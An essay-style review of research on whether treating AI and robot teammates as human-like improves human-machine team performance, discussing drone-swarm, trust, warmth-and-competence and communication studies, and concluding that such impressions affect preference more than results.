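# Does treating AI teammates as human-like improve human-machine team performance? The evidence and the arguments against it

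## What it means to see a machine as a teammate, and how to tell whether it helps

Human-machine teaming is joint work between people and autonomous agents, which are robots or software that sense their surroundings, make decisions and act towards a goal without step-by-step instruction. Suppose an operator, the person who directs or works alongside such agents, has ten drones searching a valley for a missing walker. The drones are a swarm, a group that coordinates without a central controller, and they divide the ground among themselves by exchanging signals with their neighbours. After half an hour the operator may well think of the drones as helpful or stubborn, and call them "the team". A designer can encourage this view by giving the drones names and a friendly voice, or discourage it by using serial numbers and a status panel.

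The question is whether encouraging people to see a machine as a teammate improves team performance, measured by results of the joint task such as time, accuracy and targets found. People may not prefer the team that performs best. In *Warmth and Competence in the Swarm* (Miyauchi, Groß and Chen, 2026), people watched ten simulated robots search for a target. Their preferences were far more closely related to how friendly and capable a swarm seemed than to how quickly it finished.

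The evidence doesn't show that treating AI teammates as human-like improves team performance in general. Human-like impressions affect which machines people prefer and often how much they trust them. Their effect on team performance depends on whether the impression is accurate and how the operator acts on it. Impressions of competence, clear communication and shared goals are more promising, and a machine can give all of these without seeming human.

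### Attributions, cues and labels

Anthropomorphism means attributing human qualities, such as intentions, feelings or character, to something that is not human. It takes very little to prompt it. In *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, a review of the field, Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021) note that people apply social rules to machines even when the designer did not intend it. One participant in a computer game wrote, "Almost felt like he was taunting me," about the other player, a program that moved a coloured marker around a small grid.

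Nobody had prompted that remark, whereas a human-like cue is a feature that a designer adds to invite such attributions, such as a name, a voice, a face or an emoji. A label is what someone tells people an AI system is (a tool, a teammate, an employee) while its behaviour stays the same. Studies often don't separate attributions, cues and labels, although each raises a different practical question. If operators who call their drones "loyal" also find more walkers, that doesn't show that a friendlier voice would help other operators, or that a manager should introduce the drones as colleagues.

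Describing an AI as a teammate may not even make people see it as one. In *Working With AI*, Hoffmann, Wollstein and colleagues (2026) asked people to imagine a working day with an AI system and randomly assigned them a text that presented it as either a tool or a teammate. The teammate text also mentioned communication and mutual dependence. Even so, when people rated how much the AI seemed like a teammate on a five-point scale, the two groups averaged 2.56 and 2.68, a difference that chance could easily explain.

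### The six dimensions of teammate-likeness

The most widely used account of what "teammate" means here comes from Wynne and Lyons (2018), in *An integrative model of autonomous agent teammate-likeness*. Teammate-likeness is the degree to which a person sees an autonomous agent as a teammate and not merely an instrument. It describes the person's perception, so the machine may lack the qualities the person sees in it. Wynne and Lyons divide this perception into six dimensions, illustrated here with examples from the drone search.

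| Dimension | What the person perceives | In the drone search |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic capability | The agent has the ability and the authority to act on its own judgement | A drone leaves its strip to follow a heat trace |
| Benevolent intent | The agent acts with the person's interests in view | A drone with battery to spare covers a sector the operator has neglected |
| Task interdependence | Each side needs the other's work | Drones find candidate sites; the operator decides where to send the rescue crew |
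| Relationship-building | The agent engages with the person beyond the needs of the task | The interface asks how the operator's night shift went |
| Richness of communication | Messages carry varied content, including social and emotional cues | Reports convey urgency and doubt as well as coordinates |
| Synchronized mental model | Both sides understand the task, the plan and their roles alike, and anticipate each other | Drones move to the river before the operator asks |

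Relationship-building and the emotional side of communication require something distinctively human, but the other parts of the model don't obviously do so. Even benevolent intent can simply mean that the drones' software prioritizes the operator's goals. Lyons and colleagues report the view that when people credit simple automation with benevolence, they are really crediting its designer. An operator can therefore see the drones as competent, communicative and aligned with the search, and rate them high on most of the model, without thinking of them as human.

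Lyons and colleagues distinguish human-likeness from both autonomy and interdependence. Paro, a companion robot shaped like a baby seal, evokes strong social responses but has little autonomy and shares no task with people. Factory robots pass workpieces back and forth with a person, who doesn't need to attribute humanness to them to work with them smoothly. They argue that attributing humanness does matter for an autonomous wingman, a drone that flies alongside a pilot in place of a human wingman. In their view, the drone decides so much, and the pilot depends on it so heavily, that the pilot must see it as human-like and benevolent to cooperate with it, and will otherwise continually monitor and second-guess it.

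This is a serious argument for anthropomorphism, though they offer it as a hypothesis, not a finding. It seems to claim more than it needs. The pilot they describe worries about whether the machine will help when needed, whether both understand the threats in the same way, and whether they can communicate fast enough. Benevolent intent, a synchronized mental model and good communication would resolve those worries, and it is not clear what humanness would add.

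Users do not always separate being a teammate from being human-like. In a survey that Lyons and colleagues describe, about a third of workers who used technology they considered intelligent regarded it as a teammate. "Humanness" was a prominent reason, though the researchers could not tell whether respondents meant a separate quality or were using the word to sum up the six dimensions. In *Can Machine Learning be a Good Teammate?*, Blaha and Morris drew on ratings from more than 1,100 users of smart technology, who expected a good teammate to be reliable, competent and communicative, and also to build human-like relationships. These findings show what people mean by a good teammate, but not which of those qualities makes a team succeed.

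Researchers measure teammate-likeness by questionnaire, with a set of statements for each dimension. Lyons and colleagues report that the scales distinguished between written descriptions of more and less teammate-like technology. They also report that interdependence, rich communication and a focus on the team were each separately associated with commitment to the technology, though commitment is an attitude rather than a measure of performance. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues, 2026) presents two newer questionnaires, one on how cooperative a partner seems within a single task and one on how far the whole arrangement feels like a team. The researchers hold that a sense of teaming needs a partner with at least some apparent agency, so they did not give the team questionnaire to drivers rating a car's trip planner. Across three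 studies with 409 participants, both scales were broadly reliable except for the questions about people's own contribution, which they rated about equally high whether their partner was good or bad.

### Competence and warmth

Social psychologists have a simpler scheme, first developed for judgements of other people, with two main dimensions: competence, or ability, and warmth, or friendly and cooperative intent. *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation* (McKee, Bai and Fiske, 2022) defines competence as how effectively an actor can achieve its interests, and warmth as how well its goals align with one's own. By that definition, an actor can be warm without acting friendly. Questionnaires tend to be looser. Miyauchi and colleagues asked how "friendly, approachable, or cooperative" a group of robots was, so a person might give a high rating for cooperation alone.

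McKee and colleagues tested whether behaviour alone could produce these impressions. Their 501 participants played Coins, the game with the coloured markers. A player earns a point for every coin collected, but taking a coin of the other player's colour takes two points from that player. Two of the three experiments shifted these payoffs so that nobody lost points. The researchers trained some agents to value only their own reward and others to be considerate, valuing both players' rewards. They then made half of each kind clumsy by overriding their chosen moves half of the time. Participants rated the considerate agents as much warmer, and the agents whose moves were not overridden as more competent. The agents did not need a human face or voice to create these impressions, and the warmth ratings had a sound basis because the considerate agents did leave the other player's coins alone.

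Warmth also predicted which agents people wanted to play with, and participants' impressions as a whole predicted this better than their own scores did. In two experiments, people slightly preferred agents they judged less competent. In the third, where they chose between another round with the agent and a round alone, competence made no difference. McKee and colleagues had not expected these results for competence and leave the mechanism open. The reason may be that a selfish player's skill harms everyone else in the game, and participants did prefer the clumsy selfish agent to the steady one. Search drones have the same goal as their operator, so there is less reason to expect competence to count against them.

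### From a cue to a result

To improve a team's results, a human-like cue must first change what the operator attributes to the agent. That attribution must then change either how the operator communicates with the agent or how much the operator trusts it, meaning how willing they are to depend on it. A change in trust must change reliance, which is what the operator does, such as accepting a drone's report, following its suggestion or leaving its sector unchecked. Finally, the changed behaviour must make the search faster or more accurate.

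Any of the four links from cue to attribution to trust to reliance to result can fail. Even if each had a standardized strength of 0.5, which is generous in psychology, the effect of the cue on the result in a simple linear model would be their product, about 0.06. Some links may be missing altogether. Lyons and colleagues describe an experiment in which software proposed new routes for an unmanned aircraft. Once participants could see why the software proposed a change, they complied twice as often, and the earlier correlation between trust and compliance disappeared.

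The final link, from reliance to performance, can also change sign. If the operator accepts a share *r* of drone reports unchecked, those reports have accuracy *p*, and checking gives accuracy *q*, then overall accuracy is *rp* + (1 − *r*)*q*. Raising *r* changes overall accuracy by the increase in *r* times (*p* − *q*). With *q* at 0.8, an operator who goes from accepting half the reports to accepting 70 per cent gains two percentage points if the drones are right 90 per cent of the time, and loses two if they are right 70 per cent of the time. The friendly voice may have produced the same increase in trust in both cases. The formula leaves out the time that checking takes and assumes that the operator accepts reports indiscriminately. Calibrated reliance, which means accepting the right reports and questioning the wrong ones, is better than indiscriminate acceptance at either rate.

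Few studies follow the whole chain. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 133 empirical studies and found the field fragmented, with much of the work on isolated phases of teamwork or on single problems such as calibrating trust.

### Why good ratings and good scores go together

Suppose a study finds that operators who rate their drones as better teammates also find more targets. This would not show that the operators' attitude helped. Drones that search well find more targets and also strike their operators as capable and cooperative, so the correlation would appear even if the operators' opinions had no effect on performance.

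Attig and colleagues provide a clear case of a partner's quality driving its ratings. They had 94 people play Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players cannot see their own cards and depend on a partner's hints. Each participant played with another person, with a program whose rules came from human play, and with a program trained by playing alongside the rule-based one. Programs trained with a single partner typically make more mistakes with anyone else. All hints went through a fixed interface, and participants learnt what their partner was only after playing, just before they filled in the questionnaires. On a six-point scale of cooperativity, the human partner averaged 4.1, the rule-based program 3.7 and the trained program 2.4. The gap between the two programs was about three times the gap between the rule-based program and the human partner. Attig and colleagues say researchers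 have not yet established how the ratings relate to task performance and errors.

The score can also affect the rating. Staw (1974), in *Attribution of the "causes" of performance*, raised this possibility about studies of human teams that measure how a group works and how well it performs at a single point in time. In a laboratory experiment, Staw gave work groups fictitious reports of how well they had done, and the reports changed how members perceived the way their group had worked. A 1979 replication with nearly the same title, *Attribution of the 'causes' of performance*, found almost exactly the same effect in newly formed groups. It also tested students who had worked together for twelve weeks, and their shared history did less to offset the reports' influence than the researchers had expected. An operator who rates a machine teammate just after seeing "target found" on the screen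 is in much the same position as the members of these groups.

Attitude may still affect results. Lyons and colleagues note that in human teams, cohesion and performance improve each other. A correlation between attitude and results may therefore reflect effects in both directions.

Correlations between ratings are even weaker evidence. In the vignette study by Hoffmann and colleagues, seeing the AI as a teammate correlated at 0.80 with feeling team cohesion. But one questionnaire included the item "the AI and I together form a social unit" and the other "I have a good relationship with the AI", which are nearly the same, and nobody in the study worked with an AI. Bonny and Wynne, in *Will human-autonomy teaming (HAT) mean that AI will be viewed more as…*, showed people simulated conversations between a user and an AI. People who saw the AI as more human-like also found it more trustworthy,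 useful and acceptable. Bonny and Wynne suggest that fostering human-likeness can improve the outcomes of teaming, but these ratings alone don't show that.

### Designs that can separate the two

The remedy is to assign the supposed cause at random and hold the agent's behaviour constant. What a study can establish then depends on which link it manipulates. *Is it me or is it us* (Müller, Graf and colleagues, 2025) varied how autonomous an agent was and measured whether 94 people felt they were in a team with it, which is evidence about whether people see a machine as a teammate, not about how well the team performs. *What Happens When Humans Believe Their Teammate is an AI?* varied belief alone, by studying 46 teams made up entirely of people and leading some of them to think that teammates were autonomous agents. Walliser (2017), in *Social Interactions with Autonomous Agents*, ran two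 experiments on team perception and team development and reports that both improve "teamwork outcomes". That phrase can cover how the team felt as well as what it achieved, so the meaning of any such claim depends on which outcomes were measured.

For the ten drones, a good experiment would give every operator the same search software, making the same discoveries and the same mistakes. Half the operators would hear named drones with a friendly voice. The others would hear the same information in a plain voice rather than read it on a screen, so that the effect of friendliness wouldn't be confused with the advantage of not having to read. The researchers would ask for ratings midway, before anyone knew how the search had ended, log which reports each operator checked, and time the rescue. If the operators with friendly drones did better, the names and friendly voice caused it. It would be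 harder to establish that they worked by increasing trust, because nobody assigned trust at random. But the researchers could see from the log whether those operators had checked fewer reports, and whether the ones they skipped were ones they could safely skip.

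## How operators judge simulated swarms

A designer can easily give one robot a friendly voice, but in a swarm of ten drones it is harder to say whose voice it would be, because no single drone is in charge. The operator also cannot judge the search by watching one drone, because a drone that flies off on its own may be lost or may be covering ground that no other drone has reached.

Watching all ten robots at once doesn't solve the problem. Nam, Li and colleagues point out in *Trust of Humans in Supervisory Control of Swarm Robots* that a swarm's overall behaviour emerges from robots reacting to their neighbours, which makes the group's state and performance hard to perceive. The operator also controls the swarm indirectly, by influencing the rules that individual robots follow and then waiting to see what the group does.

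Prospective users have similar worries. In *Mutual Shaping in Swarm Robotics*, a large retailer said it would not trust a swarm in its warehouse because it would not know where everything was at any moment, or why it was there. A representative of the space industry considered swarms too unpredictable for the industry ever to accept them. Most of the organizations said they would trust a swarm, though usually with a condition. A museum, for example, wanted proof that the robots wouldn't damage its collection.

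People seem to judge a swarm by how it looks when they can't see how well it is doing. Nam, Walker and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting Trust in Human Control of Swarms via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that operators on a simulated search mission tended to base their decisions on the swarm's physical characteristics rather than its performance. Their trust ratings depended most on how well the robots' headings lined up and how thinly the robots were spread. Operators may therefore trust a swarm that is in tidy formation but finding nothing. Better displays may help. A 100-person study in *Designing a user-centered interaction interface for human–swarm teaming* favoured showing the swarm as a heat map, although the benefits it reports are in usability and acceptance.

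### Warmth and competence from movement alone

If people judge swarms by appearance, a designer could make a swarm seem friendlier or more capable just by changing how it moves. Miyauchi and colleagues tested this with ten simulated robots, each 7 centimetres across, in a square arena 150 centimetres wide. Three seconds into each trial, a circular target appeared at a random place, and the task was to get all ten robots inside it as quickly as possible.

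A robot could detect the target only by reaching it, and could communicate only with robots up to 36 centimetres away. It began by exploring, driving straight until it met an obstacle, then turning for a random time and setting off again. A robot that found the target kept exploring for a fixed period while broadcasting the target's location, and any robot that received the location for the first time did the same. Each robot headed for the target once its broadcasting period ended.

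The researchers varied the robots' speed, the distance they tried to keep from one another and the length of the broadcast. Five levels of each gave 125 different swarms, which took between 13 and 103 seconds to finish. Ninety people recruited online each watched 15 of them, so each swarm received about eleven sets of ratings. They used seven-point scales to rate each swarm's warmth and competence, which the questionnaire described as how "capable, effective, and intelligent" the robots were.

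The table shows how much the average rating changed from the lowest to the highest level of each setting, calculated from the regression coefficients that Miyauchi and colleagues report.

| Setting | Range | Change in warmth | Change in competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 5 to 15 cm per second | −0.02 | +0.14 |
| Separation | 4 to 36 cm | +0.35 | +0.58 |
| Broadcast time | 0 to 16 seconds | +0.69 | −0.21 |

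Only two of these changes are statistically significant. Longer broadcasting made swarms seem warmer, and wider separation made them seem more competent. Both effects are modest, since individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.5 points and even the largest possible change in a setting moved the average rating by less than half of that.

Observers' comments suggest why broadcasting mattered. In a shorter paper on the same experiment, *Human Perceptions of Warmth and Competence in Swarm Robot Behavior*, Miyauchi, Groß and Chen (2026) report that people explained warmth with phrases such as "helping" and "not leaving any robot behind". A robot that has found the target and keeps moving around to tell others looks as though it is putting the group first. It is actually running a timer, but the information it passes on is still useful to the other robots.

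The competence ratings also had some basis. Observers rated swarms as more competent when the robots kept farther apart, which lets them cover more of the arena, and the shorter paper associates wider separation with better performance. But speed significantly affected how long the task took, and observers did not rate faster robots as more competent. Broadcast time also affected completion time, but neither paper reports the direction. Longer broadcasting delays the robot that does it and may save time for the robots it reaches, so the swarms that looked warmest could have been faster or slower than the rest.

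### Preferred swarms and effective swarms

Observers also rated how much they would prefer each swarm as a team. Miyauchi and colleagues predicted this preference from the competence rating, the warmth rating and the actual completion time, reversed so that a higher value meant a faster swarm. They standardized all three predictors, so each coefficient gives the change in preference for a one-standard-deviation rise in that predictor, with the other two held constant. The coefficients were 0.92 for competence, 0.74 for warmth and 0.12 for reversed completion time.

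Other things being equal, people preferred faster swarms. But taken at face value, the results imply that a swarm would have to be more than seven standard deviations faster to make up for seeming one standard deviation less competent.

That comparison understates how much performance matters. A fast swarm may also look competent, and any preference it gains that way is included in the model's coefficient for competence, not the one for speed. If being one standard deviation faster raised the competence rating by 0.3 standard deviations, the total benefit would be 0.12 + 0.3 × 0.92, or about 0.40, more than three times the published coefficient for speed. Miyauchi and colleagues don't report how strongly completion time and competence ratings were related, so the true total is unknown.

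The comparison also favours ratings over recorded time as predictors of preference, because the same person gave the competence, warmth and preference ratings within moments of one another, while the simulator recorded the time. An observer who cares only about speed but misjudges it by eye will prefer the swarm that looked quick, and will probably rate it as competent too. The competence rating would then predict that observer's preference better than the true time does.

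People may therefore prefer less effective swarms partly because they can't tell which swarm is more effective, rather than because they don't care about results. Either way, a buyer who chooses between swarms by watching them could easily pass over the faster one. But if poor information is the cause, showing the buyer the completion times would help more than making the fast swarm friendlier.

In the coin game that McKee and colleagues studied, participants' impressions of the agents also predicted their preferences better than their own scores did, even though they earned a bonus for every point. In the first experiment, scores accounted for about 36 per cent of the variation in which agents participants preferred, and impressions for about 44 per cent. In the third, where participants could choose to play alone, the corresponding measures of fit were 0.10 and 0.24. The odds of choosing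 the agent roughly doubled with each unit of rated warmth. Competence had not made agents more popular in the coin game, but it was the strongest predictor of preference for swarms, whose skill did not disadvantage the observers.

Some players in the coin game said their impressions had changed how they played. One found an agent "too nice" and therefore "tried not to take many points from them". Such restraint would raise the joint score under the game's rules, so an impression of warmth may have improved the pair's result. But the evidence is anecdotal, and the effect depends on the player being able to take points from the agent. An operator can't exploit search drones in this way, so warmth can't improve the result by discouraging exploitation.

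### Joining the swarm

Miyauchi and colleagues ran a second study in which people worked in a swarm instead of watching one. They sorted the 125 swarms into four groups by whether observers had rated them above or below the median on warmth and on competence, and chose ten from each group. In a laboratory, sixteen new participants each controlled one robot while the other nine ran automatically. They steered with two keys and pressed buttons to broadcast the target's location or move to it. Each person played 20 rounds of up to a minute and earned a 50 pence bonus for each success.

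The new participants' ratings followed the same broad pattern as the observers'. Swarms that observers had rated high on both warmth and competence averaged 5.0 for warmth and 5.9 for competence among the new participants, while those rated low on both averaged 4.4 and 4.6. But the new participants rated the first group lower than the observers had, and the second group higher. Miyauchi and colleagues conclude that taking part shifted people's perceptions.

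A simpler explanation is regression to the mean. The researchers chose these swarms because about eleven observers per swarm had rated them high or low, and some of those ratings would have been extreme by chance. New raters would tend to give less extreme scores even if they only watched. Unlike the observers, the participants also worked in a laboratory, against a time limit and for a bonus. A new group of observers rating the same forty swarms would have shown how much of the shift came from taking part.

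Warmth ratings fell when people steered one robot in the kinds of swarm that observers had liked best. Miyauchi and colleagues note that people tend to see members of their own group as warmer than outsiders who behave identically. If steering one robot had been enough to make people see the others as fellow members, ratings should have risen for every kind of swarm.

The second study comes close to addressing team performance, but it doesn't test whether people who thought well of their swarm reached the target sooner. Such a test would have to compare people who had the same swarm but different opinions of it, because separation and broadcast time affect both completion time and ratings. Participants also rated "joint effort", meant to capture their sense of belonging to the team, but the paper reports no result for it. The paper's title refers to "effective" teams, and its advice is to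 design swarms that people prefer. Its evidence supports the claim about preference, but doesn't show that preference makes teams more effective.

### Trust ratings and targets found

Nam and colleagues compared operators' trust ratings with results. Twenty people with no swarm experience supervised 32 simulated robots searching a 200-by-200-metre area for 100 hidden targets. In some five-minute trials the operator chose the swarm's direction, and in others a search algorithm did. In a mixed version, control passed back and forth, with an on-screen recommendation to switch when the swarm was finding few targets. At least every 30 seconds, operators rated their trust in the swarm on a slider from −10 to +10.

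| Who steered | Average trust | Targets found | Average correlation between trust and current performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | 5.1 | 74 | −0.08 |
| Operator and algorithm by turns | 4.0 | 66 | −0.01 |
| Algorithm | 2.6 | 56 | 0.14 |

The correlations show that, while operators were working, their trust had almost nothing to do with how well the swarm was doing. Even the highest correlation, 0.14, corresponds to about 2 per cent of the variation. Across the rows, the more trusted swarms also did better on targets, probably because a change in who steered affected both trust and results. The algorithm coped less well than people, perhaps because of the obstacles, and Nam and colleagues suggest that operators disliked having no control.

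The correlation was somewhat higher when operators had less to do. In the mixed version, it was 0.27 while the algorithm steered. It was 0.12 while the operator steered, which is too small to distinguish from chance. Nam and colleagues suggest that the lighter workload left people free to notice how the search was going. If so, performance affects trust once people can see it, but that is no reason to think that greater trust improved performance.

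Operators' trust in the swarm was somewhat related to how they controlled it. When they had sole control, they trusted the swarm slightly less when correcting its course (4.8 against 5.1). In the mixed version, trust averaged 1.9 when operators switched control themselves and 4.0 when the system switched it for them. But operators who trusted the swarm less overall did not switch more often, and they almost never switched without an on-screen alert recommending it. The alert seems to have influenced when they took over more than their overall trust did.

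Operators who trust a swarm more interfere less, but it also isn't clear that this would help them find more targets. *Levels of Automation for Human Influence of Robot Swarms* (Walker, Nunnally and colleagues, 2013), which reports an earlier search experiment, found that swarms needed some human steering in spaces full of obstacles and narrow passages, but that steering beyond a certain point made them perform worse. Extra trust would therefore help operators who steer too much and harm the performance of those who already steer too little.

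### Four drones with names

Operators can more easily treat drones as individuals when they can tell them apart. In *Teammates Instead of Tools* (2022), 41 people each worked with four simulated drones, with names such as Maverick and Stryker, to find and classify soldiers along several routes. The participants then chose the route with the fewest enemies for a convoy. Each person flew four missions, with the drones doing a different share of the work in each.

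In the manual condition, the drones photographed possible targets and the operator classified them. In the advice condition, the operator saw a message giving what a drone "thinks" the target is. In the consent condition, the drone's answer was already filled in and the operator confirmed or changed it. In the veto condition, the drones' answers stood unless the operator went back and corrected them. The drones were correct about 92 per cent of the time throughout.

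Operators' teams identified significantly more targets correctly under consent and veto than under manual or advice, but trust ratings did not differ significantly across the four conditions. The researchers had excluded six people with unusually high or low scores for trust or distrust, which may have made a difference in trust harder to detect. Performance improved largely because the drones did more of the classification. Under veto, the drones would have correctly classified 22 of the 24 targets they found even if the operator had done nothing.

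Under veto, operators also left more misclassified targets uncorrected than in any other condition. The researchers suspect complacency. Trusting the swarm slightly more would not help an operator in this position.

Operators' ratings of how well the team had worked were not a reliable guide to its results either. They rated advice the least effective arrangement, at 3.3 on a five-point scale, against 3.7 for manual and 4.1 for consent. The main decision was the convoy's route. Nobody chose the wrong one under advice, but four of the 41 operators did under manual. Wrong choices were rare in every condition, so the difference may be due to chance.

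The study can't show whether the names helped, because the drones had names in every condition. It's also uncertain whether people came to see the drones as teammates. Ratings of how well the team coordinated hardly varied, and 10 to 20 per cent of participants in each condition skipped that question. The researchers wonder whether some participants didn't think of the task as teamwork.

### When members of the swarm fail

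Engineers value swarms partly because they can keep working after losing some of their robots. An operator who sees a tenth of the robots stop moving has to decide whether to keep relying on the rest. In an experiment by Capiola and colleagues, people watched recordings of simulated swarms and said they would be less willing to rely on those that had lost more robots. However, the viewers had nothing at stake and could not intervene.

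In *Exploring the Effects of Swarm Degradations on Trustworthiness Perceptions* (Hamdan, Capiola and colleagues, 2021), 23 operators each supervised a swarm of 256 simulated robots through six three-minute searches and earned ten cents for every target found. One minute into each search, between 5 and 50 per cent of the robots failed. From then on, the operator could change the swarm's direction once or leave it alone. Leaving it alone can be the better choice because a swarm may need time to reorganize itself, and researchers call this restraint "neglect benevolence". The study measured reliance by how long operators waited before stepping in.

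After each search, operators rated the swarm's trustworthiness on three statements. One of them, that the swarm "had my best interests in mind", is close to what other studies mean by warmth. The trustworthiness ratings correlated at 0.35 with how willing operators said they were to rely on the swarm. Both measures were almost unrelated to how operators treated the swarm, as measured by how long they actually waited, with correlations of −0.01 for trustworthiness and −0.10 for stated willingness to rely on it.

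This is weak evidence that the two are unrelated in general. The pandemic cut data collection short, and Hamdan and colleagues acknowledge that the study was too small. Waiting time is also an ambiguous measure of reliance. Operators may redirect the swarm at once because they have a good idea of where to search, or wait because they have none. On average, they waited 33 seconds when 5 per cent of the robots had failed and 14 seconds when half had. The difference was in the expected direction, but individual times varied so much that it was not statistically significant.

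The analysis also covers only the operators' behaviour. It doesn't relate ratings of the swarm to the number of targets found, although participants' pay depended on it. Lyons, Capiola and colleagues returned to the subject in 2025 with a review, *Examining the human-centred challenges of human–swarm interaction*, which Miyauchi and colleagues cite for work on how people calibrate their reliance on swarms and how this affects the task.

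The studies that compare ratings with behaviour or results find weak relationships or none. They don't rule out a benefit from favourable impressions, because none changed how competent, communicative or well-intentioned the machines seemed while keeping their behaviour the same. Nam and colleagues varied who did the work, as did *Teammates Instead of Tools*, and Hamdan and colleagues varied how many robots broke down. Either change could affect the mission directly, whatever the operator thought of the machines.

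### Trusting one drone or the whole swarm

When one drone fails, the operator also has to decide whether to trust the other nine less. This is reasonable if the cause is a programming fault, since all ten run the same software, but a broken motor isn't evidence that the others will fail. An operator who can't tell these cases apart may abandon a swarm that still works or keep trusting one that is about to fail.

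Researchers disagree about whether people usually see several agents as parts of a single system, so that distrust of one spreads to the others, or judge each agent separately. Chung and Yang, in work summarized in Purdue University's *New Paper on Individual Trust Bias Published in Human Factors* (2026), found that this varies from person to person. When participants judged one agent in the presence of another, some moved their ratings of the two closer together, fewer moved them further apart, and some did neither. Experience may help people tell agents apart. According to PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms*, experienced pilots could distinguish reliable drones from unreliable ones.

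Human-like cues may affect how far distrust spreads. Lopez et al. (2022), in *Enhancing component specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design*, had people use simulated smart-home systems with several components, one of which became less reliable. Trust changed for all the components when they shared one voice, but fell only for the failing component when the system had four voices. This is more useful than a general increase in trust, because people doubt the component that is actually failing. But the number of voices did not affect how people used the systems.

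For the ten drones over the valley, separate names and voices might likewise keep the operator from distrusting the others when one drone's camera breaks. This would work only if the operator could tell the drones apart and the fault were specific to that drone. In a swarm of 256, nobody could keep track of separate voices, and a single voice for the whole group might lead the operator to blame every drone for each failure.

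## How communication affects coordination

Separate voices may help an operator tell which drone is failing, but the drones' messages also need to be useful. Suppose drone 4 turns back halfway along its strip. If it sends no message, the operator must guess whether it has detected something, lost its signal or run short of power, and may order it back to work with three minutes of battery left. If it reports "Battery low, returning to base, east half of strip unsearched", the operator can send drone 5 to finish the strip without having to ask what happened.

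That message contains the drone's state (its battery is low), its goal (to return to base) and information the operator will soon need (where the gap is). Knowing the state and the goal, the operator can predict where the drone will be in a few minutes and won't mistake its return for a fault. The operator also doesn't have to ask about the gap and won't make the more serious mistake of marking the whole strip as searched.

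*Assessing Communication and Trust in an AI Teammate* (Bhatti, Demir and colleagues, 2021) uses the term "anticipatory pushing" for sending teammates information they probably need, without being asked. Researchers think this depends on a shared mental model, which Wynne and Lyons call a synchronized mental model. To recognize that the unsearched ground is worth reporting, the drone's software needs a representation of what the operator is trying to do. When this works, the team coordinates without having to discuss how.

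Unrequested messages also take time to read. If reading a message takes *r* seconds, asking for the same fact and waiting for the answer takes a further *a* seconds, and the operator needs the fact with probability *p*, then volunteering it takes *r* seconds of the operator's time, while leaving the operator to ask takes *p*(*a* + *r*) seconds on average. Volunteering therefore saves time when *p* is greater than *r*/(*a* + *r*). If reading takes 3 seconds and asking takes 12, the drone should volunteer anything the operator has more than a one-in-five chance of needing. Ten drones that announce every turn would waste the operator's time. But the formula holds only if the operator knows what to ask, so it understates the value of warnings about problems that nobody suspects, such as a fogged camera.

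The drone can do all of this without sounding human. A message's content is the information the operator can act on, and its manner is how it expresses that information. "Maverick here, I'm worn out and heading home!" sounds more human than the battery report but has less content, because it leaves out the unsearched ground. Manner can also convey content. An urgent tone shows which report to read first, and "I think" can signal doubt, though a priority code or a percentage would convey the same information. Content can also make machines seem more human-like. For example, observers found swarms warmer when the robots spent longer broadcasting a target's location.

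### Talking to a synthetic pilot

If thinking of a machine as a person helps a team coordinate, teams that talk to it as if it were a person might do better. Cohen, Demir and colleagues studied such language in *The Dynamics of Trust and Verbal Anthropomorphism in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2021). In a simulated reconnaissance aircraft, 22 pairs of people, each a navigator and a photographer, worked with a "synthetic" pilot to photograph targets. The navigator sent the pilot the route and its speed and altitude limits. The pilot flew the aircraft and negotiated speed and altitude with the photographer, who then told the others whether the picture was good.

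All three communicated by typed chat. In this Wizard of Oz study, a trained experimenter in another room played the pilot, using a restricted vocabulary to imitate an earlier software pilot. Participants had a crib sheet to help them phrase messages that the pilot would appear to understand. Each team flew ten 40-minute missions over two days, with 12 to 20 targets in each mission. From the second mission on, displays failed and the pilot sometimes gave wrong information or took the wrong action. In the last mission, a simulated cyberattack sent the aircraft towards enemy territory while the pilot claimed to be following orders. The researchers measured performance by how many of these failures a team overcame.

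Two experimenters coded the messages as they came in. They counted a message as personifying if it called the pilot "he", "she" or "they", attributed human states to it ("What do you feel?") or used polite words such as "please" and "sorry", and as objectifying if it called the pilot "it" or "synthetic agent". The coders' agreement was 0.74 for objectifying language and 0.51 for personifying language, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Personifying language may be harder to recognize because "please" can reflect how someone thinks of the pilot or just how they usually type.

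A later analysis, also covering 44 participants who worked in pairs with a synthetic pilot, found that neither personifying nor objectifying language was related to team performance. Objectifying language was associated with lower ratings of the pilot's trustworthiness and human-likeness. Personifying language did not correlate with trust or ratings of human-likeness, so people may call a machine "he" or say "please" to it simply because that is the easiest way to talk.

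These results don't rule out a modest benefit. With 22 teams, a correlation has to reach about 0.42 to be statistically significant, and inconsistent coding makes any real relationship look weaker. Both kinds of language were also rare, partly because the crib sheet contained neither.

The changes over time suggest that the pilot's performance shaped the teams' language, rather than the reverse. Over the missions, teams got better at overcoming display failures but worse at overcoming the pilot's own failures. The photographers, who interacted most with the pilot, trusted it less by the end. Personifying language was less common in missions 8 and 9 than in mission 2, and objectifying language became more common. These language changes are tentative because the overall tests for change across missions were not significant. Cohen and colleagues suggest that people came to see the pilot as less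 human-like and more tool-like as it kept failing. If so, training operators to say "she" instead of "it" wouldn't improve results.

Cohen and colleagues propose monitoring this language to decide when the agent or people should respond. A rise in objectifying messages could prompt the agent to explain or apologize for its errors, and a rise in both objectifying and personifying messages, as happened during the cyberattack, could prompt people to intervene. Monitoring could be useful even if the language doesn't affect performance, but the messages would need to be coded more reliably.

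The pilot in these experiments was designed to communicate poorly. Bhatti and colleagues ran another 30 teams on the same simulator, with a pilot that ignored misspelt or unclear messages and never volunteered information. The navigator volunteered more information to the pilot than anyone volunteered to any other teammate. When equipment and the pilot began to fail, the two people trusted each other more and the pilot less. The pilot's silence may have contributed to the loss of trust, but its malfunctions alone could explain it, and no team had a pilot that volunteered information for comparison. Bhatti and colleagues also propose defining trust as the expectation that teammates will share information others need, which would make a link between trust and information sharing partly true by definition.

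### True clues and human voices

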